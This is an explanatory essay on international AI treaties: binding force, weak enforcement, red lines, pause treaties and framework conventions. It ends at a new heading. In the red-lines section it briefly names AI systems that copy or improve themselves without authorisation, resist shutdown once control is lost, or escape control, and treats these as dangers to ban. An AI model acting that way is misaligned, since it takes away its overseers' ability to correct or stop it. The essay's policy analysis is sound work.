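# How much an international AI agreement should bind states when enforcement is weak

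## What it means for an AI agreement to bind states

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sets common rules or expectations among governments for building and using AI. Some agreements are treaties, which create legal duties, but most so far are declarations and recommendations, which do not. Pressure for firmer agreements grew in late 2026. In November, the UN Secretary-General urged states to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Brussels was also reportedly considering a global deal after the US midterm elections (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

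No world authority can force a state to keep an international AI agreement, so its drafters have to decide how many duties to make binding, how exact and demanding to make them, and who should bear them. Some people want only a few precise prohibitions for now. Others prefer a broad treaty with light duties, to which states add detail later. A more worried group wants strict limits on AI development itself, while sceptics of early lawmaking would start with voluntary commitments. Each position rests on an assumption about how a legal duty affects a government that would rather not comply. A requirement that developers test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) before releasing it can serve as the test case.

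### How a treaty comes to bind

The basic rules for treaties are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The convention largely writes down customary law (rules that states already follow because they regard them as law), according to LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. This matters for AI because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so most of the convention's rules apply to the United States as customary law.

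A state takes on a treaty duty only by consenting to it, and for large treaties consent usually comes in two steps. A minister or head of government signs the text. The state then ratifies it, formally declaring itself ready to be bound, normally after some domestic approval. In the United States two-thirds of the Senate must agree, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A signatory that has not yet ratified has only a narrow duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by announcing that it will not join. If the United States signed a testing treaty and the Senate never voted on it, an American company could release an untested model and the United States would probably have breached no duty.

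Under most multilateral treaties, a state that ratifies is not bound until a set number of states have ratified and the treaty enters into force. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. For example, a government could accept the testing duty but reserve the right to exempt military systems.

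Once the treaty is in force for a state, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the state to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party cannot cite its domestic law as an excuse for not performing the treaty. If a national court struck down the testing statute, the government would still be in breach towards the other parties.

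How much a state must do depends on whether it has a duty of result or a duty of effort. A state that promises that no untested frontier model will leave its territory has a duty of result. It breaches that duty if such a model gets out, even if the company deceived the regulator. Under a duty of effort (lawyers often write "conduct" or "due diligence"), the state must make a proper effort: pass a law, pay for inspectors, act on warnings. An untested release is then not enough by itself to show a breach. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of effort. It found that Serbia had breached this duty at Srebrenica because it had not used the means it had, and the court did not require proof that Serbia could have stopped the killing. An AI treaty will probably rely on duties of effort, because private companies do most of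 the development and governments see only part of it. The drawback is that disputes about breach become disputes about whether a government tried hard enough.

Legal force is only one part of what scholars call hard law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal define hard law by three properties: how binding its obligations are, how precise they are, and how far states delegate interpretation and enforcement to third parties such as courts. Law is softer when any of these is weaker. By this standard, a ratified treaty that requires states to "promote safe AI" but creates no tribunal is fairly soft. Abbott and Snidal see advantages in both kinds of law. Hard law makes promises more credible and leaves less room for self-serving interpretation, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments more, which they resist most when they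 don't know how an issue will develop.

Diplomats tend to use "soft law" more narrowly, for declarations, codes and pledges with no legal force. This usage is easier to work with here because a treaty duty binds even if it is vague, and exact wording does not make a pledge binding.

### What can follow a breach

If a party to the testing treaty lets a company release an untested model, the easiest response for another party is to protest through a diplomatic note, a public accusation, or an argument at the next meeting. It may also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling a research exchange or, where no trade agreement forbids it, tightening controls on chip exports.

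Countermeasures go further, since they would be illegal if they did not answer an earlier breach. One example is suspending landing rights that an aviation treaty guarantees. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply. Its response must be proportionate, aim to get the offender to resume its duties, and not involve force.

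Parties can also suspend the treaty itself, but only for a "material" breach. Article 60, as reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), defines this as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend it alone if the breach specially affects that party or radically changes every party's position. Disarmament is the standard example of the latter, and a limit on AI development could well be another.

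Suspending obligations in response to a breach works tolerably in trade, where withdrawing a tariff cut hurts the offender's exporters. It is an odd remedy for AI testing, because the injured state would respond to an untested release by letting its own companies skip their tests, exposing the public to more risk.

A state or a group of allies can impose sanctions within the limits just described, but only the UN Security Council can order every UN member to take part. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments most likely to be accused of violating the agreement could each veto sanctions.

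Courts also depend on consent. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, by special agreement, through a treaty clause or by a standing declaration. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. Even when a state wins, the losing state may not comply. In 1986 the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, which later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

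Trade law went furthest towards compulsory judgment, and its record is mixed. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which operated from 1948, the losing state could block the report against it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) cites an earlier count in which only two-fifths of rulings for the complaining state led to full compliance, and nearly a third led to none. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT in 1995, removed that veto by requiring a consensus of members to reject a report. But any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the appeals body had only one of the three judges it needed to hear a case.

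Enforcement here means penalties that others impose on a state for breaking a duty. It is weak in all of these examples for similar reasons. The injured states have to agree on what happened, carry out the punishment themselves, and bear the burden of doing so, while the strongest offenders can often shield themselves. A breach can still have consequences, but how far the threat of retaliation can hold a treaty together is a separate question.

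Enforcement inside a country can be far stronger. Once a government has written the testing duty into national law, its regulator can fine a company and its courts can order a model off the market. Enforcement is weak at the international level, where someone would have to make the government pass that law, keep it, and apply it to a company it regards as a national asset.

### Five choices inside the word "scope"

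People who argue over whether an AI treaty should have a wide or narrow "scope" often mean different things by the word. Drafters face at least five choices, and deciding one doesn't settle the others.

Drafters set a treaty's scope, in the strict sense, by choosing which subjects and which actors it covers. The subjects are activities and risks. A testing duty might concern biological weapons alone, or also cover cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of human control over AI. As for actors, a treaty normally obliges states, so it reaches companies only through what governments must make them do. Drafters can also leave out whole groups, most often armed forces. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records declarations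 in which Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

Depth is how far a duty requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Suppose a country's developers would test eight of their next ten frontier models without a treaty. A duty to test all ten then has a depth of two models. If the treaty causes those two extra tests, the state has complied for all ten models, but the treaty's effectiveness, meaning the change it causes, is two tests. The state would also comply fully with a duty to test seven, but that duty would have no effect.

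Precision is how exactly the duty defines a breach, and it is easy to confuse with depth. "Publish a national AI strategy by 31 December 2027" is precise but requires almost nothing of states, while "Ensure that no AI system escapes human control" could require an enormous amount without specifying what.

Finally, participation means how many states accept the duties and which ones. A treaty creates no duties for a state that does not join. For frontier testing, which states join matters more than how many, because a hundred ratifications from countries without frontier developers would leave most of the relevant models outside the treaty.

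The research literature draws these distinctions differently. Scholars of international organisations often call the number of members "width". Bearce and colleagues do so and explicitly exclude the range of issues, arguing that issue scope is "more akin to depth", especially in trade. That makes sense for tariffs, where each added sector means more barriers for members to cut. It fits AI less well, since a treaty could list twenty risks and require almost nothing on any of them. The same paper separates *de jure* depth, what members have agreed to do, from *de facto* depth, how much the institution actually promotes cooperation. The latter is close to what others call effectiveness. A finding that "wide" agreements are "shallow" may therefore be about membership and results, and may not help a drafter decide how many AI risks to list.

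### One duty in three wordings

The testing duty could enter a treaty as a general standard: *Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that developers assess frontier AI for serious risks before release.* This is a duty of effort. A government would breach it by doing nothing and, arguably, by adopting measures that were plainly a sham. Parties could still argue over anything between a sham and a serious programme. A leaked memo about a single model could not settle the matter, because someone has to read the country's laws, budgets and inspection records and judge whether they are "appropriate". A review body the parties trust could do this; without one, each party judges for itself. Few states would refuse to sign. Those most likely to refuse are governments that fear a tribunal will later read more into the open-ended language than they meant.

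A narrow prohibition might read: *No party shall permit the public release of a frontier AI system that has not undergone testing for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon.* A single untested release would be a breach, although the text would still need to define "frontier" and set a minimum standard for testing, or a token exercise would satisfy it. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but the evidence of testing is in the company's files, which its own regulator or a whistleblower might open. Foreign experts could probe the released model, and if they found that it gives dangerous help, that would strongly suggest, but not prove, that the developer skipped the test. Refusals would come mainly from governments that host frontier developers and dislike any legal hold on release dates, particularly those that promote models whose weights anyone can download. Countries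 with no such developers give up nothing by signing, but their signatures matter least because they have no frontier releases to control.

The most exact version uses a number: *No party shall permit the release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until its developer has run the tests in the annex and filed the results with the national authority.* Here, FLOP means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Deciding whether a release breaches this rule takes little more than checking whether the model is above the threshold and whether the results are on file. Yet an outsider may find a breach harder to detect than a breach of the biological-weapons ban. The developer knows how much computation it used, and the owner of the data centre can work out a rough figure, but a foreign government has only an estimate unless the treaty also gives it reports or inspections.

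A threshold based on training computation would also change states' reasons for refusing. The duty would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, and each government would worry about the other's undeclared training runs. Countries that hope to catch up might suspect the leaders of setting the threshold to slow them down. The threshold would also become outdated, since a developer that learns to build an equally capable model with half the computation can fall below it. The European Union faced the same drafting problem with its AI Act of 2024, which presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk but let regulators designate models below that threshold as well.

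An agreement's depth depends as much on who signs it as on its wording. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, so all three versions would be fairly shallow for EU members. For a country with no testing law, even the general standard would require new legislation.

### Which AI instruments bind anyone

Very few of the instruments that governments have adopted specifically for AI are binding, though general law, including the law of war, also applies to AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) collects 13 documents that the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. The EU's AI Act is the only regulation among them. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly as well as governments, and it covers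 providers outside Europe if their systems affect people in the EU. The European Commission can also act on it, as it did in November 2026 when, Uuk reported, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No treaty body has comparable powers over AI companies.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is one of two treaties waiting for ratifications. It imposes legal obligations on states that ratify it, and the research project ENSURED points out that earlier soft-law texts did not. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch register listed signatures from 20 states and the EU, but still no ratification other than the EU's.

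The other treaty creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). By November, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) counted 38 founding members. The treaty enters into force after three ratifications. China ratified first, as *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (Brasil de Fato, 2026) reported on 9 November, and no second ratification was known as of early December.

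Even in force, the WAICO agreement would impose few duties on its members as AI developers. Magliveras (2026), a law professor who reviews the agreement article by article, lists its functions as matching supply with demand, building capacity, and aligning strategies and technical standards, all for civilian AI. The clearest duty on members is to pay their annual contributions. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but that is a guess about future practice. He also writes that the UN's current initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation".

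| Instrument | Form | Whom it binds, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU regulation | EU member states, and companies whose AI reaches the EU market |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force at last check (October) | No one yet; one of five ratifications |
| WAICO agreement (2026) | Treaty, no entry into force known | No one yet; one known ratification of three |
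| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019, since revised) | Soft law | No one; 38 members and eight other states adhere |
| G20 AI principles (2019) | Soft law | No one |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Soft law | No one; 193 states back it |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Soft law and a forum for talks | No one |

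## The case for a few precise prohibitions

Little AI law is in force between states, so they could begin by banning a few uses or behaviours of AI outright and leaving the rest to national law or later talks. Supporters call these bans red lines, and they apply whatever the circumstances. For example, a red line could prohibit letting an AI system order a nuclear strike, or releasing a model that can walk a novice through making a biological weapon.

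States should find it easiest to agree on a few precise prohibitions, because governments that disagree about privacy, censorship and industrial policy would all lose from an engineered pandemic. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, argued in a statement in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) that if states cannot yet agree on what they want from AI, they should at least agree on what it must never do. Red lines can also demand little of states. A nuclear power with no wish to automate its launch decisions gives up almost nothing by promising not to, and it gets the same promise from its rivals. That exchange may still be worth having if each side would otherwise automate for fear that the other already had.

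A breach of a flat ban should also be easier to recognise, since a single event can break it. States that have to respond to breaches themselves can then agree more quickly that one has happened.

The remaining argument for a short list is that inspectors' time and political pressure are limited. Fifty inspectors could visit every frontier developer several times a year if they had only two prohibitions to check. With thirty duties, they would spend most of their time on ones that no government would ever penalise another for breaking. Political pressure is even scarcer. A government that is also bargaining with China over tariffs and Taiwan might raise one serious AI violation, but it will not raise fifteen. This argument seems right to most people who have watched diplomacy, though it rests more on common sense than data.

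### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to turn this idea into diplomacy is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profits, Segerie's centre and The Future Society. It began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, by demanding that governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people backed it at the launch, and it now has more than 300 such supporters and over 90 organisations. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that inspects for chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, so the idea has supporters in both the American and Chinese AI industries, which a treaty would restrain.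 However, none of the signatories can commit a state.

The organisers offer ten examples of possible red lines and endorse none of them. Six concern uses:

- AI control of nuclear launches
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass themselves off as human
- sexual abuse material and the manipulation of children
- superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations

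The other four concern what systems can do: carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve themselves without authorisation, or keep running when people have lost control and want to shut them down. Ten is already a lot for a short list. The item on children also calls for impact assessments and continuous monitoring, which is ordinary product regulation rather than a red line.

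The organisers sketched five complementary pathways to a treaty. A group of willing countries would promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS, the UN's scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which ones are clear and verifiable, and states would endorse a first set at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The UN dialogue in Geneva would refine them in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. The treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can rely on, and an independent body to oversee it. This plan doesn't match the headline demand, because states cannot have an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 if negotiations only start then.

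The organisers say they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. The same six concerns came up every time: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This consistency is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are not a representative sample of governments.

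The clearest similar call from governments came on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, had called for mandatory testing before release. They also suggested a new international body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A threshold that triggers a meeting is much weaker than a prohibition. Germany, Canada and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not.

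By late November the campaign's deadline could no longer be met. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for safeguards within a year at the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), so his own target falls in late 2027. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His proposal is closer to general risk management than to a list of bans.

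Even the nuclear red line, probably the easiest of the ten, is still only a principle that leaders repeat. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the Dutch prime minister asked UN members to make this legally binding (WORLD, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). Fourteen months later Guterres was still making the case to the Security Council (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

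### Whether the text must come first

The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines because its organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. A common objection to AI treaties is that nobody can sensibly support a ban without seeing its terms. Advocates reply that a common goal matters more than a draft, because negotiators rarely start with the terms. Trade negotiators begin with a wish to trade more and then discover what the other side won't give up. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a detailed American scheme for putting atomic energy under international control, was never adopted. From 1963 onwards, a shared wish to avoid nuclear war led states to negotiate a series of narrower treaties, working out the terms as they went. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 is a cautionary case, since governments began with different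 ideas of what should change and ended with few firm duties.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings since 2014, and many of them say that humans should stay in control. In November 2026 Guterres was still urging them to open negotiations on a treaty. Military interest in these weapons explains much of the delay, and so does the lack of an agreed definition. The law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that there was no agreement on what separates the "fully" autonomous weapons that campaigners fear from systems that armies already use.

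States can open talks without a text, but they will want one before they ratify. Negotiating a red line also mostly means negotiating its wording. Everyone opposes AI-assisted plagues, but governments must make concessions over where the line falls and who decides that a company has crossed it. Early drafts expose those disagreements, so they are useful even if negotiators later discard them.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

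Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, provide an outline of this kind. They call it a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because development can continue unless a model proves too dangerous. It would work as follows:

1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. This triggers oversight, but not yet a pause. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, choose the threshold, revise it and may add other criteria.
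2. An institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors, who may be private, check the company's security and risk management. The institutes can also require a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
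4. If they decide that it does, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development pauses.

To enforce a pause, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. They would also track chip sales and allow inspections, perhaps by an international body. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international research laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

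The duty to pause covers very few models, but it could be very deep, since a government might have to stop its leading company in the middle of a project. It is also less precise than it looks, because "unacceptable risk" will not be defined by a number, even though the threshold will be once it is set. States would have to trust the institutes' judgement of that risk, so in Abbott and Snidal's terms, the treaty makes up for low precision with a great deal of delegation.

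Scholefield and colleagues note that an AI safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results, which is a lot to ask. In the cases that matter most, an American agency would probably decide whether the United States must halt an American company, and a Chinese body would decide whether China must halt a Chinese one. At the time of the paper, China had no single official institute, and five organisations shared the work.

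The burden of proof is unclear as well. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which suggests that the developer must persuade them. But states are required to pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. Inconclusive tests, which will be common, meet neither condition.

### What made weapons bans work

The best evidence that narrow bans do better comes from attempts to ban weapons and methods of war. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) compared such attempts, from crossbows and submarines to landmines and blinding lasers. She counted a ban as successful if states adopted it and it limited use, and she found eight traits among the successes. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, it strikes indiscriminately, it isn't very effective, or armies can reach the same goal by other means. The other four are a clear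 and narrow prohibition, earlier rules on similar weapons, public campaigning, and commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon. In her article on blinding lasers, Crootof merged this list with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, to produce twelve factors, including whether the weapon is familiar, whether armed forces already have it, and whether others can identify violations.

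Crootof argues that if a ban is clearly worded, governments know what they are giving up when they ratify it, are less likely to spend research money on something plainly forbidden, and can usually spot another state's violation. Narrow wording helps too. A 1907 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", and she thinks more states might have ratified it without that phrase. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, so armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily or blind someone by accident.

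Crootof bases this on about nine cases and does not try to weigh the traits against each other, which would be hard because narrow bans also tend to require states to give up little. No party had violated the ban on blinding lasers when she wrote, but few had much reason to want them when they could use dazzling lasers instead, so the ban's effectiveness is uncertain.

Crootof warns that most of the failed bans were aimed at weapons that were extremely effective and had unique capabilities. States were fairly willing to give up bombing from balloons, but much less willing to give up bombing from the air once they had aeroplanes. She allows for exceptions such as chemical weapons, which have proved useful in battle even though the ban on them is among the more effective. She also mentions landmines, which the United States promised in 2014 to stop producing, though it sent some to Ukraine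 a decade later.

Her factors favour some AI red lines far more than others. Governments lose little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. Most have little military use for biological weapons, which a treaty already bans, so a rule against AI that helps people make them looks promising. The factors weigh against a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof predicted that such a ban would fail unless drafters made it so narrow that it covered almost nothing, and so far she has been right. AI that improves itself might seem the worst candidate, because a state could expect a decisive advantage from it and has no substitute for it.

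But an AI system that escapes control would threaten the country that built it, just as an indiscriminate weapon threatens the army that uses it. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to accept the ban, while one that doesn't will see only the advantage it is giving up. The ban's prospects therefore depend less on its wording than on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe in the danger.

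### Where exactly the line falls

Some red lines are easy to draw because they reserve a decision for humans, such as ordering a nuclear launch. Lines based on what a model can do are much harder to draw, as several of the campaign's examples show. One covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so the same model could be legal or illegal depending on how quickly software companies work. Another bans systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", which a laboratory that wants to go ahead can simply give.

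In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues described the science of testing AI models as immature, because a change in the wording of a prompt can noticeably alter a model's score and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably won't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of no practical help to a novice. A government accused on the basis of such a test would therefore have a decent defence.

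Righetti proposes starting from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, then designing a test to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. A treaty could describe an approved trial in an annex, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully.

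Either approach makes the treaty precise about procedure rather than about what counts as dangerous. A state would breach it by allowing a release without the trial or after a bad result, and other states could recognise the breach. I expect this would work tolerably, if slowly, for biological weapons. It is much harder to say what the equivalent trial would be for loss of control.

Drafters also face a dilemma that Crootof describes for autonomous weapons. If they define the prohibited systems too narrowly, states will join but the treaty will miss the systems that prompted it, and if they define them too broadly, the states that matter will stay out.

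### Working just below the line

Wherever a prohibition draws the line, developers will build up to it. This matters little when the harm is all or nothing. For example, soldiers dazzled by a legal laser get their sight back, unlike those blinded by a banned one. But AI can help with a weapon to varying degrees, and a model just short of the line is almost as useful to a terrorist as one just past it. Someone who steals the model may also be able to push it over the line by removing its safeguards or training it further.

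Drafters can set the line well below the level they fear and update it often. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest that regulators may need to revise computation thresholds every couple of months as algorithms improve. Drafters can also require tests throughout development, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. Catch-all wording would close more gaps, at the risk of repeating the mistake of 1907. These are reasonable answers, but a safety margin forbids models that are not yet dangerous. This makes the duty more demanding and agreement harder, and easy agreement was the main attraction of a short list.

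### What a short list leaves out

Many governments have other priorities. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Participants wanted frontier models under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and called for more investment in the Global South. A red-line treaty offers none of this. The study by Scholefield and colleagues does not cover jobs, the environment or global inequality.

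Defenders can answer that a country without frontier developers gives up very little by joining and can still seek a separate deal on chips or jobs. They can also argue that adding those subjects would only delay the bans. This answer is strong if a few leading AI states negotiate among themselves, but weaker at the UN, where poorer countries have most of the votes and might reasonably ask why the fears of richer ones should come first.

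Separate treaties also have drawbacks. Crootof notes that states can conclude them wherever they already agree, and can amend one without endangering the others. But each treaty will have different members, and their aims may conflict. For autonomous weapons, she preferred a framework convention with later protocols, even though she expected the convention itself to have little force on the controversial questions.

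## The case for a broad framework with light duties at first

A framework convention on AI would cover safety as well as subjects that a short list of prohibitions leaves out, such as access to chips and a share of AI's profits. Governments would join by accepting light, general duties. They would then negotiate more demanding duties one subject at a time, in protocols that each state could accept or refuse.

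*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, describes how framework conventions usually work. The convention sets objectives and gives the parties broad duties, typically to take "measures" or develop policies towards those objectives. It also creates a conference of the parties (COP), where member governments review progress and negotiate protocols, and a secretariat for administrative work. For testing, the convention might first require "appropriate measures" to assess serious risks, and a protocol a few years later could specify which tests are required, for which models, and who does the checking.

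The appeal of a broad framework is partly political, since rivals can sign general terms when they cannot agree on specific ones. Villalobos and Maas foresee two competing treaties if there is no shared framework, one among the United States and its allies on model safety, and another, perhaps led by China, on sharing AI's benefits. China's WAICO already looks a little like the second, although it has few of the duties they imagined.

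The other part of the case is that nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, and by the time they know, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A precise treaty written today could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because large treaties are very hard to amend. A framework leaves the details to later negotiators, who should know more.

Light duties set a minimum, so ambitious governments can do more at home. Villalobos and Maas concede that reluctant governments may treat that minimum as the most they need to do. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, and that they will still be deadlocked when they turn to the protocols.

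### Specific duties where states already agree

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would be broad, covering risk, standards, benefit-sharing, joint research and emergencies. Most of its duties would be general, but where states already agree, it would include specific duties and the means to carry them out. The Basel Convention of 1989 on hazardous waste took this form. It set detailed rules for shipping waste across borders but postponed rules on liability for damage until a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but too few have ratified it to bring it into force. The hybrid form therefore achieved more on shipping, which states settled at the start, than on liability.

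They add three devices to speed up the rest:

- Some verification would begin at once, even if only a basic system that the COP could build on without a new protocol.
- The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.
- States that met the treaty's standards would get something for it, such as access to other parties' markets or to AI technology.

The deadlines seem the weakest of these. A state can fulfil a duty to negotiate by attending talks and disagreeing. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to pursue talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith. Market access is more promising, because a state loses something every year it delays.

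It is harder to find duties that states agree on and that are also worth having. Writing a rule into a treaty changes little if every government already follows it, though it may make backsliding harder and give inspectors something easy to practise on. As evidence of agreement, Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions that call for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". But their examples of possible red lines include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead. Governments that endorsed the UN phrase have not agreed to such a ban, and companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

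### A light convention with a heavy first protocol

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious version in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their convention would have three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. They sketch nine possible protocols, on subjects including access to AI, the concentration of power, manipulation and military uses.

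The convention itself would mostly state principles and set up a process. The protocol on public safety, which they want first, would be far more demanding. It would sort AI into four tiers:

| Level of risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
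| Extreme | No development until safety measures are good enough |

The protocol might also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor states, and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt it first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it must eventually cover every country.

A good argument for dealing with benefits early is that governments and companies will more readily promise to share AI's profits before anyone knows who will earn them. A broad treaty could also give poorer countries a reason to care about frontier safety, because safety would be part of a bargain that also benefits them.

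However, separate protocols can let states avoid their side of that bargain. The United States could join the convention, skip the protocol on benefits and still take part in the COP. Poorer states could likewise skip the safety protocol. To prevent this, drafters would have to make one protocol a condition of the other, and the convention would then no longer impose only light duties. A government that will not accept strict limits in a treaty now also has no obvious reason to accept them in a later safety protocol, unless something changes in the meantime.

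### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the only framework convention on AI that governments have negotiated. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the text for signature in Vilnius. Under most of its duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some goal. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights and try to stop people using it to undermine courts or democratic institutions. Other articles cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority.

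Article 16 comes closest to a duty to test frontier systems. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks, and these must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party decides when testing is appropriate. On red lines, the article only obliges a government to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it already considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

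A state may be able to comply with much of the convention without changing anything. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide rather than an authoritative interpretation, the drafters chose "adopt or maintain" so that existing laws could count. Administrative guidance can count too, and the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. The convention may therefore require little new from a country with decent privacy and discrimination law, though it could require more from one with no complaints procedure or independent regulator. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the wording "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce it.

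### What it leaves out

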